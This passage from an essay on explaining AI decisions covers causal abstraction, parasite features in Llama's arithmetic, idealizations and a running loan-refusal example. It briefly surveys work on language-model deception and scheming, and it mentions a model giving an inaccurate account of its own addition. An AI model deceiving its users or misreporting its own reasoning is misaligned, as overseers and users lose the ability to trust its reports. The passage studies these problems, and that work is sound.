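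That network was built to pass the test, but trained networks usually spread each concept over many units. *Distributed alignment search* therefore treats a layer's activity as a point in a space with one axis per unit. It searches for a rotation of the axes after which swapping values along some of the new axes has the effect the algorithm predicts. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that in a network that had learned the puzzle from examples, no grouping of individual units matched the algorithm, but a rotation revealed the match. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies the search to a Llama language model and concludes that the model reasons about cyclic concepts using ordinary base-10 addition.

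A trained network seldom matches the algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. In Geiger and colleagues' general formula for such scores, the researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two outcomes, which interventions to try, and how to combine the results. Beckers and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, use the largest difference instead of an average.

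An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much these choices matter. A summary of addition keeps only the tens, so 36 + 59 becomes 30 + 50 = 80, although the true sum, 95, contains nine tens. The last digits add up to 10 or more in 45 of their 100 possible combinations. The summary is 10 too low in those cases and exact in the others, so its average error is 4.5, even though no individual sum is off by that amount.

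### When the map does the work

A rotation is a fairly simple map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, allowed maps of any complexity and proved that, under a few assumptions, any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that performs the task. The two main assumptions are that every internal state contains enough information to identify the input, and that every layer has some state that would produce each possible answer. A sufficiently complicated map can then implement the algorithm itself, even if the network doesn't, by looking up the inputs, computing what the algorithm would answer after a swap, and selecting a state that produces that answer.

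The researchers also found such maps in practice. In one task, the model read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to supply the recipient's name. Flexible maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. They could also match the algorithm to trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which were too small to learn the task. On the puzzle about matching pairs, interchange intervention accuracy was over 80% for a small untrained network.

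Philosophers encountered this problem much earlier. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 criticized loose accounts of what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. If any mapping from the object's states to the program's states counts, then far too many objects run far too many programs.

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments with names, rotations came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own. But it is unclear how simple the maps should be, because a network may store information in a form that no rotation can isolate, as small networks trained to repeat sequences do. In 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no such case in a pretrained language model, but that is weak evidence that none exists.

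A second safeguard is to test the map on content that never appeared in its training examples. Testing on held-back examples isn't enough, because that is how the high scores above were obtained. When Sutter and colleagues used names that were absent from the training examples, accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned the names rather than a general way to read the model's states.

The lender's map is a single line of arithmetic that an applicant can check, so no algorithm could be hidden in it. The objection is much more serious for a summary of a large network if the map that supports it is itself a network.

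### Carrying the one

Even simple maps can give a false result. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, which it does correctly more than 99% of the time. One hypothesis was that it uses the schoolbook method and keeps track of whether to carry a 1. Rotations had found no state that behaved like a carry, but the researchers found one when they tried a slightly more flexible map, which also stretches or skews two of the rotated axes.

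The swaps now worked as the schoolbook method predicts. The model normally answers 91 for 27 + 64, which requires a carry, whereas 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Copying the "no carry" state from the second sum into the first should lower the answer to 81, and swaps of this kind produced the predicted answer with high accuracy.

But the state contributed little to the model's accuracy. Removing it reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random states of the same size left it at about 99.1%. According to the researchers, the map had joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity. One separates sums that carry from sums that don't, and the other raises or lowers the answer by 10. The map used the first to change activity along the second, a connection the model doesn't normally make. The researchers call the result a *parasite feature*.

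Two further findings support this reading. The same carry signal could be made to change answers by amounts other than 10, although such changes have nothing to do with carrying. In another model, a similar map made it look as if the sex of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, but English has no such rule and a model does not need one to be good at English. Sutter, Yao and colleagues also prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has two such directions and the states are far enough apart.

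They acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so the small loss of accuracy is strong evidence rather than proof. Still, a researcher who relied only on swaps could have concluded that Llama uses the method described in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaccurate explanation of how it added 36 and 59.

### Familiar inputs and new ones

A summary can match a network closely on familiar cases and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small language models to close brackets in the right order, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. They then simplified one component, which finds the bracket that is still open, by compressing the signals it uses to as few as four numbers.

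The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar ones, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. The compressed signals kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. That was enough for the familiar arrangements, but the original relied on finer distinctions for the unfamiliar ones.

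A different simplification erred in the other direction. It restricted the component to its single best match at each point, and it agreed well with the original except when brackets were nested deeper than in training. On those inputs, the original got about 75% right and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who studied only the simplified version would have overestimated the original.

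Larger models trained to complete Java code showed a similar gap on JavaScript, PHP and Go. In the worst case, a model with one component simplified matched the original's correct predictions of words repeated from earlier in the code 75% of the time for Java and 61% for an unfamiliar language. But deeper nesting within Java made no noticeable difference, so unfamiliar inputs don't always widen the gap. The models were small by current standards, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Simplifying several at once might reduce agreement further.

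These results count against choosing a summary on the basis of its fit to the available data. They don't show that exact summaries are impossible, since an exact summary can't diverge from the computation in any case that the condition covers. But *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that researchers may be able to verify the condition only for states that the network itself produces, and perhaps only for some of those. If the lender had no customers in region 7, "compare with 30" would pass every check based on real applicants.

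### What to call the variable

The equation for causal abstraction doesn't restrict what a variable is called. Suppose the letter reads, "We compared your ability to repay with the threshold for your region." The variable is still income minus half of debt, minus 10 for every missed payment, so the summary passes the same tests as before, and it would still pass them if the lender called the variable "time in your job".

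But the name "ability to repay" misleads the reader, even though the structure of the summary is exact. Savings of 500 would make the refused applicant better able to repay, but their score would stay at 35 because the model has no input for savings, and the lender would refuse them again. An applicant who believed the label would waste time collecting bank statements.

Geiger, Harding and Icard give three requirements for an internal state to represent something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. The lender's score may well carry information about ability to repay, and the lender certainly uses the score. But only records of actual repayments, which no intervention on the model can supply, could show how good that information is. The letter's fault is that it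 presents the score as the applicant's ability to repay, when even a good score would only be an estimate of it.

The carry state in Llama fails the second requirement because the model doesn't seem to use it. The state does contain information about whether a sum involves a carry, so "carry" is a natural label for anyone who only observes when the state changes. A related problem affects *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many separate features that researchers then label. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites work showing that some of these features may have little effect on what the network does next.

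Some labels hold up when researchers intervene on the units they describe. Friedman and colleagues describe an image generator in which switching a unit labelled "tree" on or off added trees to pictures or removed them. They also cite research on BERT, an earlier language model, in which labels based on the examples that most activated a unit could be illusory. These separate cases don't establish how often labels fail. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) examines mathematically when changing a group of learned variables amounts to changing the concept that the group stands for.

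The lender could avoid the problem by calling the variable "your score" and giving the formula. That takes more words than "ability to repay", but an applicant who acts on the formula will get the result they expect.

### What else makes a summary good

Exactness alone does not make a summary useful. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network is always a faithful interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. There can also be more than one plausible summary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two research teams that studied the same kind of network on the same task and proposed contradictory mechanisms, although each explanation looked valid.

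To choose between explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow criteria from the philosophy of science. They give most weight to simplicity, to success in predicting data that were not available when someone devised the explanation, and to being *hard to vary*. An explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would increase

log(Acc(E)) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the observed data and k(E) is its complexity.

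Suppose again that "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan" is wrong about 3% of applicants. Read as a rule with a 3% error rate, it leaves about 0.19 bits of uncertainty per decision. Adding "except in region 7, where it takes 40" removes that uncertainty but adds eight words, or roughly 256 bits at 32 bits a word. The exception therefore shortens the total description only when there are more than about 1,300 decisions to explain. With fewer decisions, the total is shorter without the exception, even though the rule is then wrong for some applicants in region 7.

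The same criterion shows when a label is loose. Replacing "ability to repay" with "financial discipline" changes none of the predictions about the lender's decisions, so those decisions don't support one name over the other. But changing the threshold or the weight on debt makes the summary wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate explanations based on causal abstraction well for accuracy and for making claims that experiments can refute. They rate them poorly for unification, because researchers usually explain one mechanism at a time and seldom ask how it relates to others in the same network. They think more highly of *compact proofs*, which use an explanation to prove a minimum level of accuracy for the network. A better explanation allows a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed minimum, or both. No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees like these for much larger models.

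Taken together, the experiments and objections suggest that a summary in coarser variables deserves to be called faithful if it meets these conditions:

1. The map from detailed states to coarse variables is simple enough to inspect, and it also works on material that played no part in finding it.
2. Changing a coarse variable has the effect that the summary predicts, and changing anything the summary leaves out, such as the region, has no effect of its own.
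3. The summary states which cases it covers, and someone has tested it on unusual ones.
4. If it describes the model's internal steps, the model depends on those steps in normal use, so removing them does harm.
5. The names of its variables don't lead readers to expect effects that the variables don't have.

The summary "The lender compares your score with your region's threshold" meets the conditions that apply to decisions, provided the letter also gives the formula. It meets the fourth condition only if the lender's software actually calculates a score. Whether it does may not matter to a refused applicant who wants to know what to change, but it matters more to an auditor who wants to know whether the model will behave the same way after an update.

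Developers can also train for this kind of match. *CAuSE* (2025) produces plain-language explanations of classifiers that combine several kinds of input. It trains one network to give the same answers as another and to respond in the same way when internal values are swapped. How closely the networks match depends on the training, so the match still needs testing.

Geiger, Harding and Icard allow a summary to be somewhat inexact. They suggest that if a network follows a simple algorithm on all but a few inputs, that algorithm may explain more than a complicated one that reproduces every exception, partly because it lets us describe the exceptions as mistakes. This is reasonable for a network that occasionally misjudges whether two shapes match, but it would be wrong for region 7, where the higher threshold is the lender's rule.

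## Which simplifications mislead, and which do not?

Scientists often use models they know to be false. Physicists assume frictionless surfaces, and economists assume perfectly rational buyers. If such falsehoods help people understand motion and markets, an explanation of a lending model might also contain one without doing harm. But some falsehoods do mislead, and a true explanation can also mislead through what it omits. Explanation (A), "Your income was low for your debt", is true but leaves out the regional threshold.

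### A gas law and a nitrogen limit

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, compares an idealization that works with one that failed. The one that works is the ideal gas law, PV = NkT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas with N particles (k is a constant). It assumes that the particles exert no forces on one another, which is false of every real gas.

Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, show why this does so little damage. Without forces, each particle could be anywhere in the container, so the number of possible arrangements grows in proportion to Vᴺ. The pressure is kT times the rate at which the logarithm of that number grows with volume. That rate is N/V, which gives the law. Physicists can also derive a more accurate equation that includes the forces:

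PV / (NkT) = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

B accounts for forces between pairs of particles, C for triplets, and so on. In a thin, hot gas the volume is large, so the extra terms almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the first correction is about half a percent. If the gas is compressed to a fiftieth of that volume, the correction grows to about 25 percent, and the simple law is no longer a good approximation.

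Sullivan's example of a failed idealization comes from the Netherlands. When Dutch authorities calculated nitrogen pollution for permits, they counted nitrogen from road traffic only if it landed within 5 km of the road, but set no such limit for farms or industry. An advisory committee called this unbalanced in 2020, according to the Dutch health institute RIVM (2021). Suppose a new road and a new farm would each deposit 10 tonnes of nitrogen on protected land, including 4 tonnes within 5 km of the source. The calculation would attribute 10 tonnes to the farm and 4 to the road.

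Sullivan presents the limit as a way to save computing. The government instead told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that beyond a few kilometres nobody could meaningfully trace nitrogen to a single road project. But the same would presumably be true of distant nitrogen from a single farm. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, ruled against the limit in January 2021. The law firm VBK reports that since January 2022 the authorities have used a limit of 25 km for all projects, and the court accepted this in 2023.

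The new limit is also false, since nitrogen doesn't stop at 25 km. But if 9 of every 10 tonnes land within that distance, the road and the farm both come out at 9. The totals are slightly low and the comparison is right. (A uniform limit would still favour any source whose nitrogen travels unusually far.)

Sullivan explains the contrast with the philosopher Michael Strevens's idea that a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the outcome in question. Forces between particles make almost no difference to the pressure of a thin gas, but the 5 km limit changed how much pollution each source seemed to cause. The limit would have been harmless to someone who only wanted to know how much nitrogen fell beside the road.

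### Are explanation methods idealized models?

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses examples like the gas law to defend LIME and similar methods against Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong. He reconstructs the critics' argument like this:

1. The explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. Its fidelity is imperfect.
3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people a significant degree of understanding.
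4. Therefore these explanations probably don't either.

Fleisher accepts the first two steps and rejects the third. The ideal gas law has both faults, because it misrepresents how particles behave and makes wrong predictions at high pressure. Yet students who learn it understand gases better than before.

Fleisher describes three benefits of idealization and argues that LIME offers all of them. First, it simplifies, because a person could work out its weighted sum with pen and paper. Second, it shows what doesn't matter by setting it to zero, for instance by greying out the unimportant parts of a photograph. Third, it isolates one pattern by leaving out others. Biologists do the same when they explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, which makes the long-run benefit of sharing easier to see. LIME leaves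 out large changes to a case, and Fleisher thinks this suits a loan applicant, who would rather hear about a small rise in income than an enormous change in existing loans.

The bat model breaks Strevens's rule, because population size and sexual reproduction do affect evolution. This does not mislead biologists, because they all know that no bat population is infinite. Setting a factor to zero signals a simplification only to readers who can tell that the zero is false. A refused applicant who sees a chart with no bar for region lacks the knowledge to tell that region did have an effect.

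Fleisher claims only that imperfect fidelity is no objection in principle. He grants that successful uses may be rare at present, since different methods often disagree and some are easy to manipulate. He also requires the stated reasons to be true. If a lender cites low income to justify a refusal, income must really have driven the decision. His argument can therefore justify LIME's use of a straight line where the model has a curve, but not (D), "You have not been in your job long enough."

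### How to test an idealization

Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone isn't the problem. Her reply to Fleisher is that he shows what explanation methods aim for, without showing that they achieve it. Her framework, SIDEs, is meant to separate successful idealizations from deceptive explanations. It has four stages:

1. **Purpose.** What is the explanation for, and what does the reader need to know about the model for that purpose?
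2. **Idealization practice.** What kind of simplification is this, and why does it suit the purpose?
3. **Ideals and rules.** What is the simplification supposed to achieve, such as isolating the difference-makers, and what test would show that it has?
4. **What the user sees.** Do users understand what the explanation is for and how far it goes?

An idealization fails if it falls short at any stage, or if the stages don't fit together. For the stage of ideals and rules, Sullivan suggests three possible tests. Let b be the black box, e the explanation and X the full set of inputs.

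- *Map*: b(x) = e(x) for every case x. This is perfect fidelity.
- *Elimination*: b(X − Y) = b(X) for every set Y of inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing them must leave the decision unchanged.
- *Prob*: the chosen rule holds with a probability above some threshold t.

The lender's case shows how the tests differ. The explanation "Customers of our Riverside branch need a score of 40" passes the map test for every actual applicant. It fails the elimination test because it implies that the address is irrelevant, when a different address would have led to approval. Explanation (A) fails the elimination test for the same reason. It would pass if it also named the region, because only missed payments would be left to remove, and there were none.

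Explanation (B), "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan", can pass prob even though it is wrong about the applicant who reads it. If it is right about 97% of applicants, for example, it exceeds a threshold of 95%. Sullivan suggests that prob suits developers looking for faults better than people who want the actual reason for a decision.

Elimination can pass an explanation that will later mislead the applicant, because it tests only the decision already made. Suppose someone in region 7 earns 10 and owes 30. Their score of −5 is too low in any region, so an explanation that leaves out the region passes. If the letter tells them to reach a score of 30, they might raise their income to 45, score exactly 30, and be refused again because of their region.

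Sullivan concludes that LIME and SHAP both fall short. In one comparison she cites, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She knew of no experiment that tested elimination, although the sufficiency measure comes close because it removes every input that an explanation doesn't name. She relies instead on cases where researchers built models and LIME and SHAP failed to reveal the most influential input. These cases show that the methods can fail, but not that they often fail on models that weren't built to fool them.

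She also finds a problem with LIME's purpose. Its inventors wanted to help users trust a model, but people trust for different reasons. Many patients trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while other people trust a decision only after following the reasoning. An explanation designed to reassure the first group may give the second group no reason to trust the model.

Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "With a debt of 20 instead of 30, you would have got the loan." Their advocates point out that they can't be false, because they are checked against the model itself. Sullivan replies that somebody still has to choose which of many possible changes to report. The method's inventors wanted it to explain decisions, help people contest them, and show people how to change them. The right choice depends on which of these purposes the explanation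 serves. If race or gender made the biggest difference, advice on what to change has to leave it out because the applicant can't act on it, so the advice may work and still conceal discrimination.

The advice may also fail because changing one fact about a person can change others. Suppose the refused applicant sells a van to bring their debt down from 30 to 20, and without the van their income drops from 50 to 44. The new score is 44 − 10 = 34, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual was true of the model with income held fixed, but the applicant needed to know what would happen if they actually reduced their debt. Sullivan cites a survey that found most methods for giving such advice aren't designed to account for these connections. She thinks a method that estimates them with probabilities might succeed.

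### Does the falsehood itself help?

Sullivan and Khalifa argue that understanding comes from the true parts of an idealization, and that the false parts are merely convenient. Some philosophers think instead that falsehoods, such as the gas law's assumption that particles exert no forces on each other, have a special power to produce understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa accept that this assumption makes the calculation easier and draws attention to the fact that the forces don't matter in a thin gas. But the longer equation leads to the same conclusion, because its extra terms vanish in a thin gas. The assumption points to a truth only because those terms vanish, and using it for a compressed gas would mean ignoring a real influence.

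Sullivan and Khalifa question whether a simplification deserves credit for insight just because people might never have noticed the truth without it. They imagine a community whose members realise that Einstein's IQ has no effect on gases only because they believe that gas particles are thinking beings who banished Einstein. The belief leads them to a truth, but it would be odd to credit it with any insight. They add that bias and ignorance can also make things stand out. They see this as a challenge to those who think falsehoods contribute to understanding, and don't claim to have proved that a falsehood never could.

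Convenience matters more to lay readers than to physicists, because an explanation they can't follow is useless to them. Even so, the argument suggests checking whether a longer, truer version would lead the reader to the same conclusion. The gas law passes this check for a thin gas. (B) fails because adding the exception for region 7 leads the refused applicant to the opposite conclusion.

Readers also need to know where the falsehood lies. Sullivan thinks the gas law succeeds mainly because the people who use it know enough physics to see its limits. A physicist switches to another equation when a gas is highly compressed. Lay readers usually can't do the equivalent with an explanation of a model, and in the experiments on comprehension they often filled the gaps with guesses. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) defends approximate explanations in science provided they are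 true within openly acknowledged limits. (C), "Anyone earning at least 70, with debt of at most 50 and no missed payments, gets a loan", meets that condition. (B) would meet it if it began with "Outside region 7".

### Seven ways to simplify

The table sorts the simplifications discussed so far by how they affect the reasons for the decision. All the examples concern the applicant in region 7 who earns 50, owes 30 and scored 35.

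| What the simplification does | Example | Does it mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out what makes no difference | The letter omits missed payments | Not about this decision |
| Merges details | "Your score was below your region's threshold" | No, if the details matter only through the score |
| Adds a harmless falsehood | The letter rounds income and debt to whole thousands | No, because the applicant was 5 points short |
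| Leaves out a difference-maker | (A) "Your income was low for your debt" | Yes, if the reader takes it for the whole reason |
| Cites a correlate in place of the cause | "Customers of our Riverside branch need a score of 40" | Yes, if the reader acts on it |
| Stretches one case into a general rule | "Applicants who owe 20 get loans" | Yes, since income matters too |
| Invents a reason | (D) "You have not been in your job long enough" | Yes |

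Rounding, like the gas law, is a simplification that misleads only in some ranges. Rounding to whole thousands can change income by up to 0.5 and half of debt by up to 0.25, so it can move the score by at most 0.75. That can't matter to someone who is 5 points short, but if someone is only half a point short, it could make a correct refusal look like a mistake.

Leaving out a factor that made no difference to one decision can also mislead a reader who wants to know about more than that decision. In *Deceptive AI Explanations*, Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020) imagine a hiring system that is influenced by gender, and a candidate whose qualifications would have got them the job anyway. An explanation that mentions only the qualifications is a fair account of that candidate's case, but someone who read it as a description of the system would miss the bias.

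Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, argues that lay users need a simple account of the whole model, such as a short list of rules, to make sense of explanations of single decisions. Such an account would help keep them from treating one case as a general rule. But a short account of the whole model has errors of its own, and (B) is an example.

Rounding is false but harmless, while (A) is true but can mislead, so the table doesn't divide truths from falsehoods. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) helps explain how a true reason can mislead. It treats an explanation as a move in a conversation. "I was just in Rome" is a good explanation of a tan, unless the listener knows that it rained in Rome all week. In this framework, a literal listener rules out only what is inconsistent with the words, while a pragmatic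 listener also considers why the speaker chose them.

Suppose an applicant thinks it equally likely that the lender does and doesn't use regional thresholds. (A) is compatible with both, so a literal reader would still put the chance of regional thresholds at 50%. A pragmatic reader might assume that a lender with such thresholds would mention them four times out of five. After reading (A), that reader should put the chance at

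(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/6, or about 17%.

This reader reasoned sensibly from a true statement but ended up further from the truth, because they assumed that lenders usually mention what matters, and here that assumption was wrong.

### Mistakes and deception

On the standard philosophical view, *deception* means intentionally causing someone to believe something false. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that people can do this by leaving something out, without saying anything untrue. By this definition, (A) is deceptive if the lender omitted the region to hide it. If the lender's software simply prints the two inputs with the largest scores, which for this applicant are income and debt, (A) is misleading but not deceptive.

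*When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) defines deception more broadly. Unintentional deception comes from a method's limits or from human biases, and intentional deception comes from fabrication, concealment or manipulation. Tekkesinoglu also identifies a grey area between the two, in which people know about a method's limits and ignore or exploit them. A lender would be in this area if it discovered that its software was dropping the region and did nothing because complaints had fallen. Auditors would find it hard to tell this lender from one that had chosen the software in good faith.

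*From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) draws similar distinctions for language models. It separates fabrication, omission and pragmatic distortion, and it separates deception that is merely a pattern of behaviour from deception that serves a goal. It makes the second distinction because the remedies differ. Better training signals can reduce behavioural deception, while goal-directed deception calls for limits on the model's objectives and ways to detect when its goals diverge from its users'.

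A misleading simplification does the reader the same harm whether or not it was deliberate. An applicant who moves their account away from the Riverside branch wastes the same effort whether the letter's writer was careless or meant to mislead. The table of simplifications therefore leaves out intent, although intent matters for blame and prevention.

People can detect some omissions without knowing anyone's intent. Schneider and colleagues prove that if two cases differ in only one input and get different decisions, an explanation method that always leaves that input out has hidden something that affected the decision. An applicant with only their own letter can't use this result because they have no second case to compare. Two neighbours on either side of the border of region 7 could use it if they had the same finances and compared letters, as could a regulator with access to the lender's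 records.

A general measure of honesty works less well. Schneider and colleagues define *explanation fidelity* as 1 minus the relative distance between the scores an explanation reports and those of a trusted method. This applicant's scores were income +50, debt −15, missed payments 0 and region −10. If distance is measured in a straight line, an explanation that omits region still has 81% fidelity. One that halves the score for income has only 53%, although it names every factor and the direction of its effect. The measure penalizes large changes in the scores, but a factor with a small score can decide the case.

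### Four explanations and three purposes

Many researchers, including Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) in *Beware of “Explanations” of AI*, now hold that no explanation is good in itself. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) applies this view by measuring how much an explanation could improve a specified decision. It reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds that explanations reliably helped people spot deceptive texts. But for judging whether a text was positive or negative, most types of explanation contained almost nothing useful that people couldn't already see for themselves.

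The refused applicant might want to get approved next time or to contest the decision. A journalist, regulator or voter might want to decide whether the lender should use the model at all. The four explanations differ greatly in how well they serve these purposes.

| Explanation | Getting approved next time | Contesting the decision | Deciding whether the lender should use the model |
|---|---|---|---|
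| (A) "Your income was low for your debt." | Adequate | Misleading | Misleading |
| (B) "Everyone who scores 30 gets a loan." | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading about fairness |
| (C) "Anyone earning at least 70, with debt of at most 50 and no missed payments, gets a loan." | Safe, but asks too much | No help | Little help |
| (D) "You have not been in your job long enough." | Misleading | Misleading | Misleading |

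(A) is adequate for an applicant who wants to get approved, because it points to changes that work. An applicant who earns more or owes less will eventually reach 40, whatever they believe about the region. Adding figures would improve it, since someone who raised their income only to 52 would still fall short. (A) is misleading for an applicant who wants to contest the decision. They may well think an address shouldn't count, but (A) gives them no reason to raise the point and suggests there is nothing to raise.

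How (B) fails depends on whether the letter gives the applicant's score. If it doesn't, the applicant will probably assume that they scored below 30 and aim for a target they have already passed. If it does give the score of 35, (B) contradicts the refusal, and the applicant might complain about a calculation error and find out about the region by accident. An investor who only wants to forecast the lender's total lending could use (B) with little harm, provided few applicants live in region 7.

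Anyone who follows (C) will get the loan, but this applicant needs an income of only 55, and might read 70 as the minimum and give up. (C) also gives no reason for the refusal, so it doesn't help the applicant contest it. (D) doesn't help the applicant get the loan or contest the refusal. They could stay in the same job for two years and be refused again, or collect letters from employers to contest a reason the lender never used. If their income reached 55 in the meantime, they would get the loan but credit the wrong cause.

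A good explanation of the model isn't enough to decide whether the lender should use it. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even a perfectly faithful explanation wouldn't show that a model works the way the world does, even if the model's predictions always came true.

Their point about scientific models also applies to lending. The lender's full formula would show that applicants in region 7 need 10 more points, but not whether living there makes anyone less likely to repay. Perhaps the threshold was raised because a large employer in the region closed ten years ago, and that reason no longer applies. To find out, a regulator would need evidence from outside the model, such as repayment records for people who moved into or out of the region.

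### When nobody knows what the reader wants

Whether (A) is adequate or misleading seems to depend on the reader's question, but explanations also affect which questions people ask. An applicant who has never heard of regional thresholds will want to know how to get approved, because nothing in (A) suggests that there is anything to contest. Similarly, most of the law students who read explanations that left out race and gender accepted a model that used both. If a lender were allowed to judge its letters only by what readers say they want, it could make (A) adequate by keeping those readers uninformed.

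The relevant questions must therefore include those that readers would ask if they knew what the explanation had left out. A lender can't know what each applicant would ask, but it can use a survey like the one of the law students to find out which inputs people generally object to. An omission that hides one of those inputs should count as misleading even if no reader has complained. Leaving out missed payments remains acceptable for an applicant with a clean record, who would have nothing to ask about them.

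A reader may also have several purposes at once, or a letter may have several readers, and Sullivan thinks this raises the standard considerably. An explanation meant both to account for a decision and to advise on the next application has to be right about the model and about the world. She doubts that this is usually possible when the factor that makes the biggest difference is one the applicant can't change. One alternative is to give a separate explanation for each purpose, much as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond, though Sullivan warns that several explanations at once may confuse people.

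The conflict is easy to resolve for the lender's small model. The letter can say, "You scored 35. Region 7 requires 40 and other regions 30. An income of 55 or a debt of 20 would have been enough." An applicant can use this to reapply or complain, and a regulator can use it as a starting point. A model with hundreds of inputs may have too many that could have changed the decision to list in a letter. Its owner then has to leave some out, and the choice will favour some readers over others. Suppose 95 of every 100 refused applicants only want to know what to change, and the other 5 would contest the use of their address. If the letter omits the address to save the 95 a few seconds of reading, the 5 lose their chance to object.

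The harm can be greater than a few lost seconds. An applicant who reads "region 7" first may conclude that they would have to move house, and never apply again, even though paying off 10 of their debt would have been enough. A true and relevant reason can therefore make an explanation worse for someone who only wants the loan. In such cases readers' purposes conflict, and no single verdict on the explanation is right for all of them. This doesn't excuse (D), because its invented reason answers none of the questions an applicant might have about the lender's model.

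## How can an explanation be made easier without being made less true?

A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs can't fit them all into a refusal letter, and few applicants would read them all if it could. Designers have proposed putting a short version first and keeping the details for those who want them, letting readers ask questions, stating what the explanation leaves out, or having an expert read the full account on the reader's behalf. There is much less evidence that these remedies work than that the problem exists.

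### Short first, details on request

Martens and colleagues observe that explanations detailed enough for developers may overwhelm everyone else, while simplified ones may not satisfy regulators. In one of their examples, an applicant who was refused a loan receives a list of the 100 most important inputs, although earning $200 more would have been enough for approval. A layered explanation would start with the $200 shortfall and provide the list on request.

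Paterakis and colleagues would have the lower layers cover much more than the decision. They compiled 112 questions that users with different levels of expertise might ask about a model's data, training, output and quality, and they propose that a language model answer each one in as much detail as the user can follow.

Many readers will read only the first layer of an explanation, so it has to be good enough for someone who stops there. Suppose a letter to refused applicants begins with "Your income was low for your debt" and explains region 7's higher threshold on a second page that only one in ten people read. Nine in ten refused applicants in region 7 won't learn about the higher threshold from the letter. Later layers can add to what the reader believes after the first, but they shouldn't overturn it.

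The explanation "You scored 35 and region 7 requires 40. Paying off 10 of your debt would have been enough" meets that standard. The formula can come later, because reading it wouldn't change either belief. Stating the remedy right after the region should also help keep applicants from concluding that they would have to move.

Showing every layer at once can also distract people from the overview with details, as happened to some of Kulesza's participants.

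Details can also impress people who don't understand them. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe an experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and lava. The robots made identical moves but explained them differently. One displayed only unlabelled numbers, its estimates of how good each possible move was. People with a background in AI found this robot the hardest to understand, yet they judged it more intelligent and expected to be able to act on the numbers later. People without that background took their failure to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent. The researchers had included the numbers in good faith and had not expected them to increase trust. An applicant who glances at a page of weights might likewise become more confident without learning anything.

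### Letting the reader ask

Ehsan and Riedl suggest what-if questions as one remedy, because people who work through alternatives may think harder than people who receive a ready-made explanation. They propose this as a design strategy but don't test it.

Kim and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious proposal in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. A language model would work out through conversation what its user already understands and teach accordingly. They accept that this approach may sacrifice completeness and consider it less suitable for high-stakes situations in which the model might be deceptive.

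What a reader learns from a dialogue depends on what they ask. Suppose the applicant in region 7 knows that an income of 50 was too low and that 100 would be enough. They ask about 75, 63, 57, 54, 56 and 55, and learn that all but 54 would have led to approval, so they need 55. The lender could have told them this in one sentence, and the applicant couldn't tell from the six answers that their address mattered.

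A list of the model's inputs would help here, since an applicant who sees "region" among four inputs can try changing it. Few people would read a list of 300, so the tool would have to point out the inputs that people are most likely to object to. People may need such prompts even when they can question a model interactively. The six law students who questioned the bail model this way had first answered a survey that prompted them to think about race.

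The source of the answers also matters. A program can answer "What if I owed 20?" by running the lender's model on the changed application, and the answer will be right as long as the model stays the same. It can't answer "Why does my region need more points?" that way. If a language model answers both questions in the same confident tone, the applicant can't tell which answer was calculated and which came from general knowledge about lending.

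Lenders have their own reason to dislike dialogue, since it can expose thresholds they regard as proprietary. Martens and colleagues point out that even one what-if answer can reveal such a threshold, and six questions were enough to find one to the nearest thousand.

### Saying where the explanation stops

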